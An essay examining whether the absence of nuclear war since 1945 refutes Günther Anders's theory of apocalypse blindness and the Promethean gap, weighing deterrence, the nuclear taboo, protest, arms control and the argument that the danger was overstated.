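# Whether decades without nuclear war refute Günther Anders's diagnosis of apocalypse blindness

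## What Anders claimed in 1956 and what has happened since

In 1956 the philosopher Günther Anders described a failing he called apocalypse blindness, which he found in everyone, including himself. He thought people could know that humanity is able to end itself and still not grasp it, feel it or act on it. He was writing about nuclear weapons. The United States had dropped two of them on Japanese cities in August 1945, and since then it and the Soviet Union had both built hydrogen bombs. Anders thought people had made something too large for them to imagine, and that this made another Hiroshima probable.

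No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945, which seems to count against Anders's claim that nobody could properly fear the bomb. Perhaps leaders and societies understood the danger after all and acted on it. Perhaps the danger was never as large as the warnings said, or the world got lucky. Or perhaps the record doesn't refute Anders, because he described a condition and did not predict a war. Which answer is right also matters for artificial intelligence, because people now publish probabilities that it will cause human extinction, and the nuclear record is an obvious precedent to compare them with. Brewer (2026), in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight*, observes that philosophers concerned with extinction and existential risk are rediscovering Anders.

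### Anders and his essay

Anders (1902–1992) was born Günther Stern in Germany, the son of William Stern, a psychologist best known for his work on the intelligence quotient. He studied with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, married Hannah Arendt, fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of 1933 and moved to the United States in 1936. In 1950 he settled in Vienna, where he became known as a critic of mechanisation and a determined opponent of nuclear weapons (Dawsey, 2026, *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*).

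Anders found it hard to write about the bomb. In his 1982 introduction to *Hiroshima ist überall* ("Hiroshima is everywhere"), a collection of his writings on the subject, he recalled that the radio news of 6 August 1945 had left him in a stupor for years. He made a first unsteady attempt in 1952 or 1953. According to the passage that the website Aphelis reprints in French translation, he wrote little more than a confession that he could not imagine what "we" had made. His later theory more or less develops that confession and extends it to everyone else.

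The resulting essay is the last of four in Anders's *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956). The others deal with the shame people feel in front of machines, with radio and television, and with Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*. Pollman reports in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* that Anders told his friend Herbert Marcuse the book was "cobbled together". The first complete English translation, Christopher John Müller's *The Obsolescence of the Human*, appeared in 2025, where the essay is titled "On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse Blindness".

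Anders begins by arguing that the extermination camps replaced "all men are mortal" with "all men can be killed", and that since the bomb, humanity as a whole can be killed. If that happened, no one would be left to remember the past, so for Anders the past would die a second time, and it would be as if nothing had ever been.

He also denies that the bomb is a weapon in the ordinary sense. He argues that a means disappears into the end it serves, as a road does into its destination, but the bomb's smallest effect would be larger than any political or military purpose a person could have. So anyone who thinks of it as a means, statesmen included, has miscategorized it from the start. He compares enlarging the stockpiles to looking for the comparative of "dead", because they are already large enough to destroy everything.

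Anders says in the opening section that he exaggerates on purpose. Everyone plays the subject down, so he thinks a true description has to overstate it by as much as others understate it. In the book's introduction he compares this method to a microscope. This is a respectable defence of his style, but the exaggeration makes his claims harder to test, because a reader cannot always tell whether "nobody" means nobody or just most people. He repeats so often that his diagnosis includes the powerful, however, that he must mean it literally. He still insisted in his 1957 "Commandments in the Atomic Age", which Aphelis quotes in English, that those who control the apocalypse are incompetent too.

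### The Promethean gap

The German term is *prometheisches Gefälle*, which English writers translate as Promethean gap, gradient or discrepancy. Prometheus, the Titan who gave humans fire, stands for the human power to make things.

In Anders's account, people use separate faculties to plan a city's destruction, carry it out, picture the result, feel something about it and answer for it. Each faculty has its own limit, past which it stops working or stops registering any increase. People can plan and carry out the destruction of a city without trouble, but they picture it only as a blur of smoke, blood and rubble, and they can feel or answer for far less than that. He estimates roughly that people can murder thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn or regret one at most.

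Anders thinks it would probably be a biological disadvantage if a person's capacities were all equal, since each serves a different purpose. The inequality becomes a problem only when they differ so much that the person can no longer direct them at the same object. He gives the example of a bomber pilot. When an interviewer asked what he had been thinking about on his mission, the pilot said he couldn't stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

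The capacities drift apart because they differ in how far they can stretch as well as in size. People can extend what they make and think more or less at will, but they can stretch their imagination much less and their feelings hardly at all. Every advance in production therefore widens the gap, which Anders defines in the book's introduction as growing from day to day. If he is right about that, the problem extends beyond the bomb.

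Anders anticipates the objection that his distinction is just the old one between abstract thought, which covers a lot of ground, and perception, which sees one thing at a time. He grants that his distinction has some connection to that one but denies that they are the same, because destroying a city is not abstract thought and imagining its destruction is not perception.

Anders considers it indisputable that people know what a nuclear war would bring. But he argues that they *only* know it, and that such knowledge is much closer to not knowing than to grasping. Some people even say "I know, I know!" to avoid having to know any more. Better information does not solve this, in his view. Some people know far more about the bomb than others, but the president and the commander-in-chief grasp it no better than the miner and the infantryman. Anders concludes that no one is competent in this matter,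 and that power over the apocalypse therefore lies, as a matter of principle, with incompetents.

At the start of section 13, Anders claims that our inhibitions, fears, precautions and remorse shrink in proportion as our deeds grow. On this view, emotions restrain people, but least when the act is largest. Anders needs this claim because the observation that we cannot grasp mass death is close to a truism on its own. No one can mourn a hundred thousand strangers one by one, and that was as true of the Lisbon earthquake as of Hiroshima. Nor does a president need to feel a hundred thousand deaths to decide against causing them; a vague idea of them and a wish to stay alive might be enough. Anders's claim about restraint concerns conduct, so it is much easier to check than a claim about how much anyone can imagine.

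### Three historical causes

Anders calls the gap the main root of apocalypse blindness. Because the gap belongs to human beings in general, it does not explain why people in the 1950s in particular were so calm. Earlier generations had worked themselves into terror of the end of the world over much slighter omens, without newspapers or radio to spread the news. Anders turns to history to explain the difference.

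Belief in progress comes first, in section 14. Anders argues that someone who believes history gets better by itself cannot conceive of a bad end. For that person there is no end, because improvement never stops, and nothing is really bad, because the bad is only what has not yet improved. Such a person can no more take in the idea of a bad end than the idea of a spatially finite universe. Anders thinks that losing the fear of hell changed people as deeply as the Copernican revolution did, because the expectation of judgement had taught them to be afraid on the required scale. He says he isn't proposing to bring hell back. Giving up the belief in progress does not help much, at least not soon. Many people had given it up by 1956, but Anders holds that their attitude to the future had not yet changed, because attitudes lag behind opinions too.

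In section 17, Anders argues that people soon stop taking a thing in when the division of labour, property, censorship or force denies them any say over it. A German proverb says that what I don't know doesn't bother me, and Anders adds that what I cannot do anything about does not concern me. He says people live with the bomb exactly as people in Nazi Germany lived with the extermination camps. He thinks whether many thousands of people knew of the camps is the wrong question, because they probably did know but never took it in. Acting on the knowledge was never an option for them, so they lived on as though they did not know.

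In section 18, Anders argues that a person in a large modern organisation joins in more than acts. Employees perform a step, never see the finished thing, and stop when the siren goes rather than when anything is complete. The product's purpose is considered none of their business. Any work counts as moral and any product as morally neutral, so a decent person can help to make poison gas or a hydrogen bomb and go home with a clear conscience. In Anders's phrase, conscientiousness has taken the place of conscience. He had in mind the defendants in the trials for crimes against humanity, who seemed sincerely puzzled that anyone should hold them personally responsible. He thought they had behaved much as their offices and factories had taught them to.

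Anders also explains how this leads to apocalypse blindness, though the link is less obvious than the one from progress. He argues that people who pursue a goal look ahead to the time in which they will reach it. Workers who repeat the same motion until the end-of-shift siren have no such future in view, so they cannot see that the future might end. People who regard every product as morally neutral will also find it silly to hear that one product is absolutely immoral.

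These causes fit poorly with Anders's insistence that presidents are as blind as everybody else. A president can believe in progress like anyone else, but he has more say than almost anyone over whether the bomb falls. If people stop taking in what they cannot affect, the person who gives the order ought to take in the most. Somebody at the top also sets the purpose of the work, which the clerk never sees. Anders has partial replies. In section 5 he argues that a nuclear attack would come about through so many partial steps by so many offices that nobody would have done it, and that the people in charge leave the weighing of gains and losses to computers, which can only handle finite quantities. In section 8 he adds that the men who happened to gain this power are as suited to finite things as the rest of us. This last reply rests on the gap rather than on the historical causes. If leaders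 turned out to be more frightened than their publics, section 17 would explain it fairly well, but section 12, where the president fares no better than the miner, would not.

### Four claims to test

The diagnosis runs together several things that could be true or false separately:

1. Nobody imagines or fears the danger adequately, presidents included.
2. People's behaviour shows this. There is no panic, and mass protest does not prove mass fear.
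3. The gap makes a repetition of Hiroshima probable.
4. People ought to stretch their moral imagination until it matches what they can do.

Anders claims that the blindness is universal, so a few good counterexamples should weaken his case. He concedes some partial ones. He mentions the agitation among scientists, which struck him as the first case in history of apocalyptic fear breaking out among the non-religious, and he had met a few people who were frightened, chiefly by how little fear they could feel. But the word "adequately" makes his claim hard to test, because a defender can always answer that a frightened leader was not frightened enough. The fair test is whether the fear was enough to change what the person did, and Anders's passage about shrinking inhibitions commits him to saying that it would not be.

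His claim about behaviour is the weakest of the four as it stands. In section 11 he looks for fear and finds none, not even as much as an influenza epidemic would cause. Vienna, Paris, London and New York were full of talk about an "age of anxiety", but he thought the talk was merchandise, because everybody spoke about fear and very few spoke out of it. In section 14 he grants that organised mass actions against atomic weapons were under way, but denies that they prove millions of people fearfully expected the end. He has a point, since people can sign a petition without being afraid. But he treats calm as evidence of blindness while refusing to treat protest as evidence against it.

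Calm also has other explanations. People who think war is unlikely will be calm, and so will frightened people who still have to go to work in the morning. Anders gives no way to distinguish them from people who are blind to the danger. He offers anecdotes, such as the pilot and his refrigerator, or the man on a train near Frankfurt in 1952 who smiled as he asked why the Americans shouldn't drop the bomb, given that neither the Russians nor anyone else was there for any purpose. The stories are vivid, but nobody could estimate a population's state of mind from them. Archives and opinion surveys are better evidence, and they may or may not support his diagnosis.

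The statement about probability comes from the 1982 introduction, where Anders, in his old age, describes something he had thought some thirty years earlier. He recalls that shortly after that first attempt at writing, he saw what was fearful in the situation: the possibility of another Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which he immediately corrects to "probability", rested precisely on the gap between what people can imagine and what they can produce. He gives no figure and no date. The event he calls probable is the destruction of more cities, a much smaller thing than the end of humanity.

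Parts of the 1956 essay already suggest that nuclear war is probable. At the end of section 5, Anders says that nothing stands in the way of the bomb's manufacture and use, because the sheer number of people involved makes it impossible to prevent. In section 20 he wonders whether those who then controlled the bomb might even be unable *not* to use their power. But in the closing pages he says that the threat is only ever postponed and would hang over people even if the worst never came. That passage best supports the view that he was describing a condition. Of the four claims, eighty-one years without nuclear war bear directly only on the one about probability, and even that claim could still be true, since a probable event can fail to happen.

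Anders concludes from this gap, in section 13, that the decisive moral task of the age is to train the imagination and the feelings until they can take in what human hands can do. He calls for "moral stretching exercises" but admits that he can describe only the moment before they begin, when a person calls across the gap to an unwilling imagination and a lazy heart. In section 16 he extends the exercise to time, because people's actions now reach generations whom they do not think of as their concern. He quotes a proverb about greeting the unborn as neighbours, which comes from Molussia, an invented country he liked to quote. He accepts that this sounds like religious practice, and Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* likens it to the spiritual exercises of Ignatius of Loyola. But Anders argues that a mystic strains towards something beyond human reach, whereas people built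 the bomb themselves.

Anders says he doesn't know whether people can stretch their capacity to feel. If they can't, the situation is hopeless, but he thinks a moralist cannot accept that untested and has to make the attempt, at least on himself. He does not resolve the problem that the more rigid human feeling is, the stronger his diagnosis but the less likely his remedy is to work. Perhaps for that reason, the essay ends with a more practical proposal that doesn't require great powers of imagination. Individuals would publicly swear never to take part, even indirectly, in making, testing or using the bomb.

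### The record since

In the last lines of the essay, Anders hopes for a day when people will count the apocalyptic fears of the 1950s among the nightmares of the past and will say only that words like his were "superfluous pathos". Anyone who thinks that day has arrived can point out that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. That period includes the whole Cold War and the thirty-five years after it.

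There has been no nuclear war since Anders published in 1956, though the number of states with nuclear weapons has grown from three to nine. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them then. Russia has since taken the Soviet Union's place, and France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired their own. The world's stockpile peaked at roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000, most of them Russian or American.

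In section 9, Anders withdraws his own phrase "supposing the bomb were used" as too optimistic, because in his view states were using it all the time. He argued that possession alone was blackmail, whatever the owner intended, and that the tests were not tests, since their fallout was real and had already killed a Japanese fisherman. No nuclear weapon has been exploded against an enemy in war since Nagasaki, but that record leaves out the possession and testing that Anders counted as use.

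The fall in the stockpile would not have impressed Anders much either. He thought the arsenals of 1956, a small fraction of their later size, could already end the world, and that beyond that point more bombs did not increase the danger. By the same reasoning, cuts do not reduce the danger until too few bombs are left to end the world.

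## The case that restraint, deterrence and arms control prove him wrong

Anders claimed that people's inhibitions shrink as their deeds grow. According to the restraint reading, governments' conduct since 1945 shows that he was wrong. Leaders with nuclear weapons have accepted stalemate and even defeat without using them. They have paid for large conventional forces so that they could fight by other means, and they have signed treaties with their main enemy to limit the number of warheads. It is hard to explain why they took so much trouble to avoid a danger they couldn't see.

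Defenders of this reading attribute the absence of nuclear war to deterrence, a taboo, plain fear, or treaties and the protesters who pushed for them, and many cite more than one. The implications for Anders depend on how much people had to understand for any of these to work. He agreed that everyone knows what a nuclear war would do and denied only that anyone grasps it. A restraint that requires only knowledge would therefore weaken his claim that another Hiroshima was probable much more than his claim that people are blind.

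### Deterrence

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the bomb had kept the peace so well that its slow spread to more countries might be good. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he explained that "to deter" literally means to stop someone by frightening him. A state defends itself by making an attack hard to carry out, whereas it deters by threatening to make the attacker suffer more than he could gain, even if his attack succeeds. Purely deterrent forces can't keep an attacker out, but enough of them must survive a surprise attack to hit back.

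Waltz argues that the closer a state comes to winning something big from a nuclear enemy, the more it invites retaliation, so it can safely pursue only small gains, which are rarely worth a war. If fighting starts anyway, both sides have reason to draw back, because each fears that the loser will use bigger warheads. Waltz also expects an attacker to assume that the victim cares more about keeping its land than the attacker does about taking it, which makes the victim's threat to retaliate easier to believe. And a country that can retaliate doesn't need extra territory as a buffer, which removes one of the old reasons for conquest.

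Waltz notes that Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia in 1853 and blundered into the Crimean War, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev acted cautiously in the Cuban missile crisis. He concludes that states are more careful when they expect a war to be ruinous than when they expect it to do them little harm.

This only appears to contradict Anders, because he and Waltz were writing about different harms. Anders was concerned with the harm people do to others, which he thought stops registering after a few deaths, while Waltz was concerned with the harm people expect to suffer themselves. Deterrence links the two harms, because a leader who destroys the cities of an enemy that can hit back should expect to lose his own. Fear of that loss can deter him even if he feels nothing for the enemy's dead.

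A leader doesn't have to understand very much to be deterred. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, which is critical of Waltz, quotes his view that "not much is required to deter", since even a low probability of a highly destructive attack is enough. Anders estimated that people can imagine perhaps ten dead. On Waltz's view, a president who can imagine his own death and his capital in ruins can be deterred without ever thinking about the end of humanity or the generations that would not be born. So deterrence could work on people exactly as Anders described them. This is a serious problem for Anders's inference from the Promethean gap to a probable repetition of Hiroshima, but it gives no reason to doubt that the gap exists.

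The main evidence for deterrence is the peace since 1945. Waltz pointed out that the Second World War began twenty-one years after the First ended, whereas thirty-five years had passed since 1945 without a general war among the major states. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who popularized the term "the long peace", wrote in a 1986 article quoted by International Policy Digest that the Cold War had produced the century's longest stretch of stability between great powers. In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, published in 1990, Waltz called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace".

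But Waltz gave the bomb only part of the credit. He thought that a world with two great powers was safer in any case, because each knew who the danger was and could judge the other's strength without guessing what allies would do. If he was right, some of the caution of the Cold War did not depend on anyone understanding nuclear weapons. There has been no nuclear war in the thirty-five years since the Cold War ended, which suggests that the two-power system was not essential, though there have also been fewer confrontations between great powers to test this. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* says more bluntly that, whatever the theorists claim, "we don't really know" why there has never been a thermonuclear war.

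Anders denied that the bomb could be a means to anything. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his Nobel lecture *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), argued that states had successfully used nuclear weapons for influence for sixty years. He thought the weapons were too precious to waste on killing people when their owners could hold them in reserve and make other countries hesitate. Anders would have agreed about the facts, since he called such threats blackmail and counted them as use. But a threat that reliably makes a superpower hesitate is a means in the ordinary sense, and Anders's argument that the bomb is too big to serve any purpose applies only to exploding it.

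The more worrying objection is that deterrence keeps the weapons ready, because a threat to retaliate with disassembled missiles in storage would not be credible. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nuclear states had 4,012 warheads deployed on missiles or at bomber bases in January 2026. The Wire (2026) reports that states keep between 2,100 and 2,200 of these at high readiness. Waltz's reasoning explains why nobody would choose to start a war with them, but it offers much less reassurance about a false alarm or a commander who thinks the war has already begun.

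In 1958 the philosopher Karl Jaspers admitted that terror and self-preservation might postpone the catastrophe. But he thought, as Bousquet recounts in *Nuclear existentialism* (2024), that the calculations of the "mere intellect" could not prevent it for ever, because miscalculation, desperation or a wish for collective suicide would eventually bring it about. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) makes the same point about Waltz's long debate with Scott Sagan, who feared accidents and organisational failures. A single failure would prove Sagan right, so Waltz has to be right every time. Waltz thought it odd to expect an unhappy nuclear future after a happy nuclear past, but it isn't odd if one failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

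### The nuclear taboo

Deterrence also can't explain why nuclear states didn't use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. The Soviet Union lost a war in Afghanistan without using them, as Nina Tannenwald notes in her book *The Nuclear Taboo*. Fear of the bomb also didn't stop non-nuclear states from fighting nuclear ones. China attacked American forces in Korea, North Vietnam fought them, Argentina attacked Britain in the Falklands in 1982, and Iraq attacked American forces and Israel in 1991. These states may well have assumed that their enemies would not use nuclear weapons.

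These wars test Anders's claim about inhibitions better than the stand-off between the superpowers does, because a leader who ordered a nuclear attack would have had much less to fear for himself. Schelling likewise says that every instance of restraint he discusses concerned a possible attack on a country without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union held back from attacking each other because of the prospect of retaliation.

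Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She distinguishes the taboo, which is a belief that such use would be wrong, from the fact that nobody has done it. The taboo is also a "bright line" that any use, however small, would cross.

Tannenwald's cases are American, and three of them come after 1945: the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. In the summer of 1950 the North Koreans had driven American and South Korean troops back to a perimeter around the port of Pusan, and Americans began to discuss the bomb in public. Schelling says the successful landing at Inchon removed the need for a desperate defence of Pusan, but after China entered the war, President Truman said publicly that using the bomb was under consideration. In December Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to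 Washington to plead with him not to use it. Arms Control Today's *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora’s Box*, a review of Tannenwald's book, reports that the administration secretly moved weapon components to the western Pacific and that military planners found suitable targets. For ethical reasons, Truman was reluctant to go further, and State Department advisers worried that using the bomb on Asian people again would put the "mark of Cain" on the United States.

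Korea is an ambiguous case, though. The Soviet Union, China's ally, had the bomb by then, and Tannenwald herself sees the moral and political worries as reinforcing a policy of keeping the war from spreading. Schelling says he cannot recall anyone at the time worrying much about setting a precedent.

The best evidence that a taboo existed is that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, tried to get rid of it. In February 1953 he told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons, and in October he said it must somehow remove the taboo on their use. A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy document under which nuclear weapons would be as available as other munitions. In March 1955, during a crisis over the island of Quemoy off the Chinese coast, he told a reporter he saw no reason not to use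 them on strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet. Schelling, who takes these quotations from McGeorge Bundy's history of the period, thinks Eisenhower was exhorting people more than announcing a decision. Dulles would hardly have put so much effort into removing the taboo if it had restrained nobody.

Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted nuclear weapons treated as ordinary weapons, and in February 1956 he predicted that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. Anders, who dreaded the bomb, wrote that same year that nothing stood in the way of its use. The two forecasts were much the same, and so far both have been wrong.

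The official attitude changed within a decade. From 1962 Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, campaigned to reduce NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons, and in September 1964 Lyndon Johnson declared that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". Johnson said that no nation had used one for "19 peril-filled years" and that doing so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling is especially impressed by the nineteen years. Johnson was treating the record of non-use as something valuable that a president could destroy. If Schelling is right, the record has lasted partly because each year of non-use made the next more likely. Anders defined the gap as growing from day to day, and he has no obvious way to explain an inhibition that grew alongside it.

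The later cases are less decisive than they look. American leaders considered nuclear weapons during the Vietnam War but did not use them, according to Brown University's summary of Tannenwald's research. But Schelling says the United States was "spared from temptation" in the Gulf War. Iraq had chemical weapons, and he is confident that if it had used them to devastating effect, and the president had thought it essential to escalate beyond conventional weapons, the military would have chosen nuclear ones. He also says that he never read or heard any public discussion of Soviet nuclear use in Afghanistan, and that nobody would even have thought of it. That is fair evidence of what the West expected, but rather weak evidence of what Soviet leaders considered.

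People apparently had to grasp very little for the taboo to work. By the end of the 1950s engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners thought that at least these should be exempt. If leaders had held back because they pictured the destruction, they should have been willing to exempt them. Instead the aversion spread to everything nuclear. When somebody proposed in the 1970s to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, Schelling watched arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss the idea without giving an argument. Tannenwald likewise says that the taboo has become more unthinking and taken for granted over time.

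So the taboo makes the Promethean gap matter less, though it doesn't close it. A person can obey a rule against all nuclear weapons without being able to imagine what a nuclear weapon does. The public oath that Anders proposed at the end of his essay is also an absolute rule, and on this point the history supports his oath more than his moral stretching exercises.

People who follow a rule without thinking might drop it just as thoughtlessly. Schelling said that the taboo was not guaranteed to survive, and wondered whether it could have repaired itself if Truman had broken it in Korea. The horror of Hiroshima might have returned with greater force, or the bomb might have proved useful and become normal. In some survey experiments, the public's aversion already looks weaker than the word "taboo" suggests. No explicit treaty backs the prohibition either. The World Court found in 1996 that nuclear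 use would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state defending its very survival. Even Tannenwald, in her 1999 article *The Nuclear Taboo*, accepts that "sheer luck" played some part in the outcome.

### Fear and protest

Anders found hardly any fear in the 1950s. Yet Waltz's whole account of deterrence depends on governments being frightened, and Schelling thinks the "traumatic October of 1962" contributed to the revulsion that Kennedy and some of his advisers felt towards nuclear weapons. According to Bousquet, several philosophers of the period hoped fear would save people, including Jaspers, Hans Morgenthau and Anders himself, who wanted to amplify it. If fear did restrain leaders, Anders was right that it was the remedy but wrong to think that hardly anyone was capable of feeling it.

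One difficulty with giving fear the credit is that fear doesn't always make people careful. Waltz says that when each side could destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack, the fear of such an attack gives both a strong reason to strike first. Fear restrains governments only if they also believe that striking first would not save them, which depends on what weapons each side has and where it keeps them.

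The other difficulty is timing. Bousquet writes that the danger of a major nuclear war receded from public consciousness for thirty years, until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. There was no nuclear war in those years either. Perhaps habits formed in more frightened times outlasted the fear, or perhaps leaders had fewer occasions to be tempted to use nuclear weapons. Either way, widespread fear can't have been necessary throughout to prevent nuclear war. And a leader may fear defeat, disgrace or his own death without grasping the end of humanity.

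Public protest is harder for Anders to explain away. He granted that people were organising against atomic weapons but denied that this proved they were afraid. Tannenwald's history of the taboo makes it less important whether they were. She argues that a grassroots antinuclear movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons did much to create the taboo, mainly in the first fifteen years after 1945. The United States consistently resisted them because it wanted to remain free to rely on its bombs. The strategic stalemate between the superpowers also contributed, but only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo had already appeared. On this account, the protesters had to make nuclear use politically damaging for presidents, whether or not presidents could imagine its effects.

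They kept doing so for decades. During the Carter administration in the late 1970s, an antinuclear reaction helped keep the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill people with radiation while doing little damage to buildings, out of production. Opponents argued that such a usable weapon would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. They were looking past the small bomb to the larger ones that might follow, which is closer to the foresight Anders demanded than anything in Waltz.

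Tannenwald's account also goes against Anders's claim in section 17 that people stop taking in what they have no say over. The protesters had far less say over the bomb than Dulles did, yet they seem to have taken it in better. The account doesn't show that most people understood the danger, since a determined minority can change a government's calculations while everyone else goes on as before. But Anders's diagnosis covers everyone, and a minority large enough to help change how states act is too large to treat as a minor exception.

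Anders belonged to that minority himself, and warnings like his may have helped to prevent nuclear war, which would have pleased him. A person who shouts that the house is on fire isn't mistaken if the neighbours then put it out. If protest did help to keep the bomb out of use, the pathos that Anders hoped would one day look superfluous was not superfluous, and his mistake was to think that almost nobody could hear it.

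### Arms control and its lapse

Governments can easily say they abhor nuclear war, so their spending to avoid one is more revealing. Schelling's best example comes from the 1960s, when the Kennedy administration pressed NATO to build expensive conventional forces so that a war in Europe need not become nuclear. The official Soviet line was that a non-nuclear war there was impossible, yet the Soviet Union spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in any war that was bound to turn nuclear. Schelling calls this unacknowledged arms control, as real as if the two sides had signed an agreement. It is some of the best evidence against Anders, because two governments spent a great deal, for years, to leave themselves an alternative to nuclear war.

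Schelling also notes that the United States learned only in 1961 that its warheads needed exceptionally secure protection against accident, theft and unauthorised use. This helps Anders a little, because he published during the fifteen years in which the world's leading nuclear power had not recognised that need. The restraint reading is therefore much stronger as a claim that governments learned than as a claim that they understood from the start.

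From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, also limited their long-range nuclear forces by treaty. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty followed in 1991. Its successor, New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, quoted in ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* (2026), credits decades of diplomacy with helping to cut the world's nuclear arsenal by more than 80% from its Cold War peak.

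Treaties of this kind require more of governments than deterrence does. Each side has to see that its own build-up is part of the danger, and accept that an enemy's inspectors may be worth more to it than a few hundred extra warheads. The agreements also have to outlast the leaders who sign them. But negotiators had more ordinary motives too, such as predictability. *The Aftermath* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that both countries planned how to modernise their forces by assuming that neither would exceed the limits. New START also still let them deploy 3,100 strategic warheads between them. Anders thought the arsenals of 1956 could already end the world, so a limit that high would have given him little reason to withdraw his diagnosis.

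New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, which ended the exchange of data. The US State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits afterwards. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the central limits for another year. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally replied, according to Xiaodon Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. The United States wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to join disarmament talks with the two countries while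 its forces are so much smaller than theirs.

Either country could now expand its deployed arsenal quickly. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that the United States could put nuclear weapons on its bombers within days or weeks, and add perhaps 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. If both loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, though the Federation thinks this highly unlikely. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world's usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, before the treaty lapsed.

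The wider treaty system is also in trouble. The 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, which Iran refused to accept.

If the treaties are proof that governments understood the danger, their lapse is some evidence that this understanding has weakened. A defender of the restraint reading can correctly reply that deterrence and the taboo don't depend on New START, and that no state has used a nuclear weapon since it expired. But deterrence and the taboo are the restraints that require the least imagination, so a defender who relies less on treaties has less evidence against Anders's claim that people do not really grasp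 what they have made.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher, in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), traces the vow to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The three presidents also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text contained no timetable or plan for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Negotiations had not begun by December, according to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), which called the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". Anders had a low opinion of people who say "I know, I know!" about the bomb. But Reagan and Gorbachev signed an arms treaty two years after their vow,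 and Gorbachev signed START with George H. W. Bush in 1991, so arms control can follow such a declaration.

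## The case that nuclear war was never as likely as the warnings said

Waltz, Schelling and Tannenwald disagree about what prevented nuclear war, but they all assume that something had to. According to the overstatement reading, little was needed to prevent it, because nuclear war was never as likely as people warned. This would refute Anders on different grounds, since the calm of the 1950s, which he attributed to blindness, may have reflected a more accurate judgment of the danger than his own.

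The American political scientist John Mueller has defended this view since the 1980s. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), he argues that nuclear weapons have mattered little in history, except by frightening governments into wasteful and damaging policies. He put the point most sharply in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), after listing feared nuclear disasters that never happened: "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." This is a false choice, because people may have seen the danger and dealt with it, and surviving a risk of, say, one in four doesn't require being the luckiest people in history. Mueller's historical argument is much better.

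### Why the great powers did not want another war

Anyone who says the bomb kept the peace assumes there would have been a war without it. Mueller denies this in his 1988 article *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who had been through it could think of another without horror.

The obvious objection is that the First World War was horrible too and didn't prevent the Second. Mueller replies that Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States would probably never have started the Second World War, which was started by other countries that wanted territory. After 1945 the only countries able to start a world war were the United States and the Soviet Union, the two big winners of the last one, and both were fairly content with what they had. He adds that even Hitler might have been satisfied with Stalin's empire,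 apart from the division of Germany.

Mueller also thinks the Soviet leaders preferred revolution and subversion to conquest. In 2018 he cited the historian Vojtech Mastny, who had concluded after long study of the documents that nuclear deterrence was irrelevant to a war the Soviet Union did not wish to launch. George Kennan, who devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, wrote in 1987 that he had never believed Soviet leaders thought overrunning Western Europe was in their interest.

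If Soviet leaders had been tempted to invade Western Europe, they had good reason to expect a long war. Stalin knew how much American factories could produce, because the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots during the Second World War while fighting Germany and Japan itself. Mueller argues that a Soviet army in Paris would have been in the same position as Japan after Pearl Harbor. It would have gained a lot but been unable to stop the United States from mobilising. The Korean War then showed that the Americans would fight even for a place they had called peripheral, and Moscow sponsored no more invasions like it.

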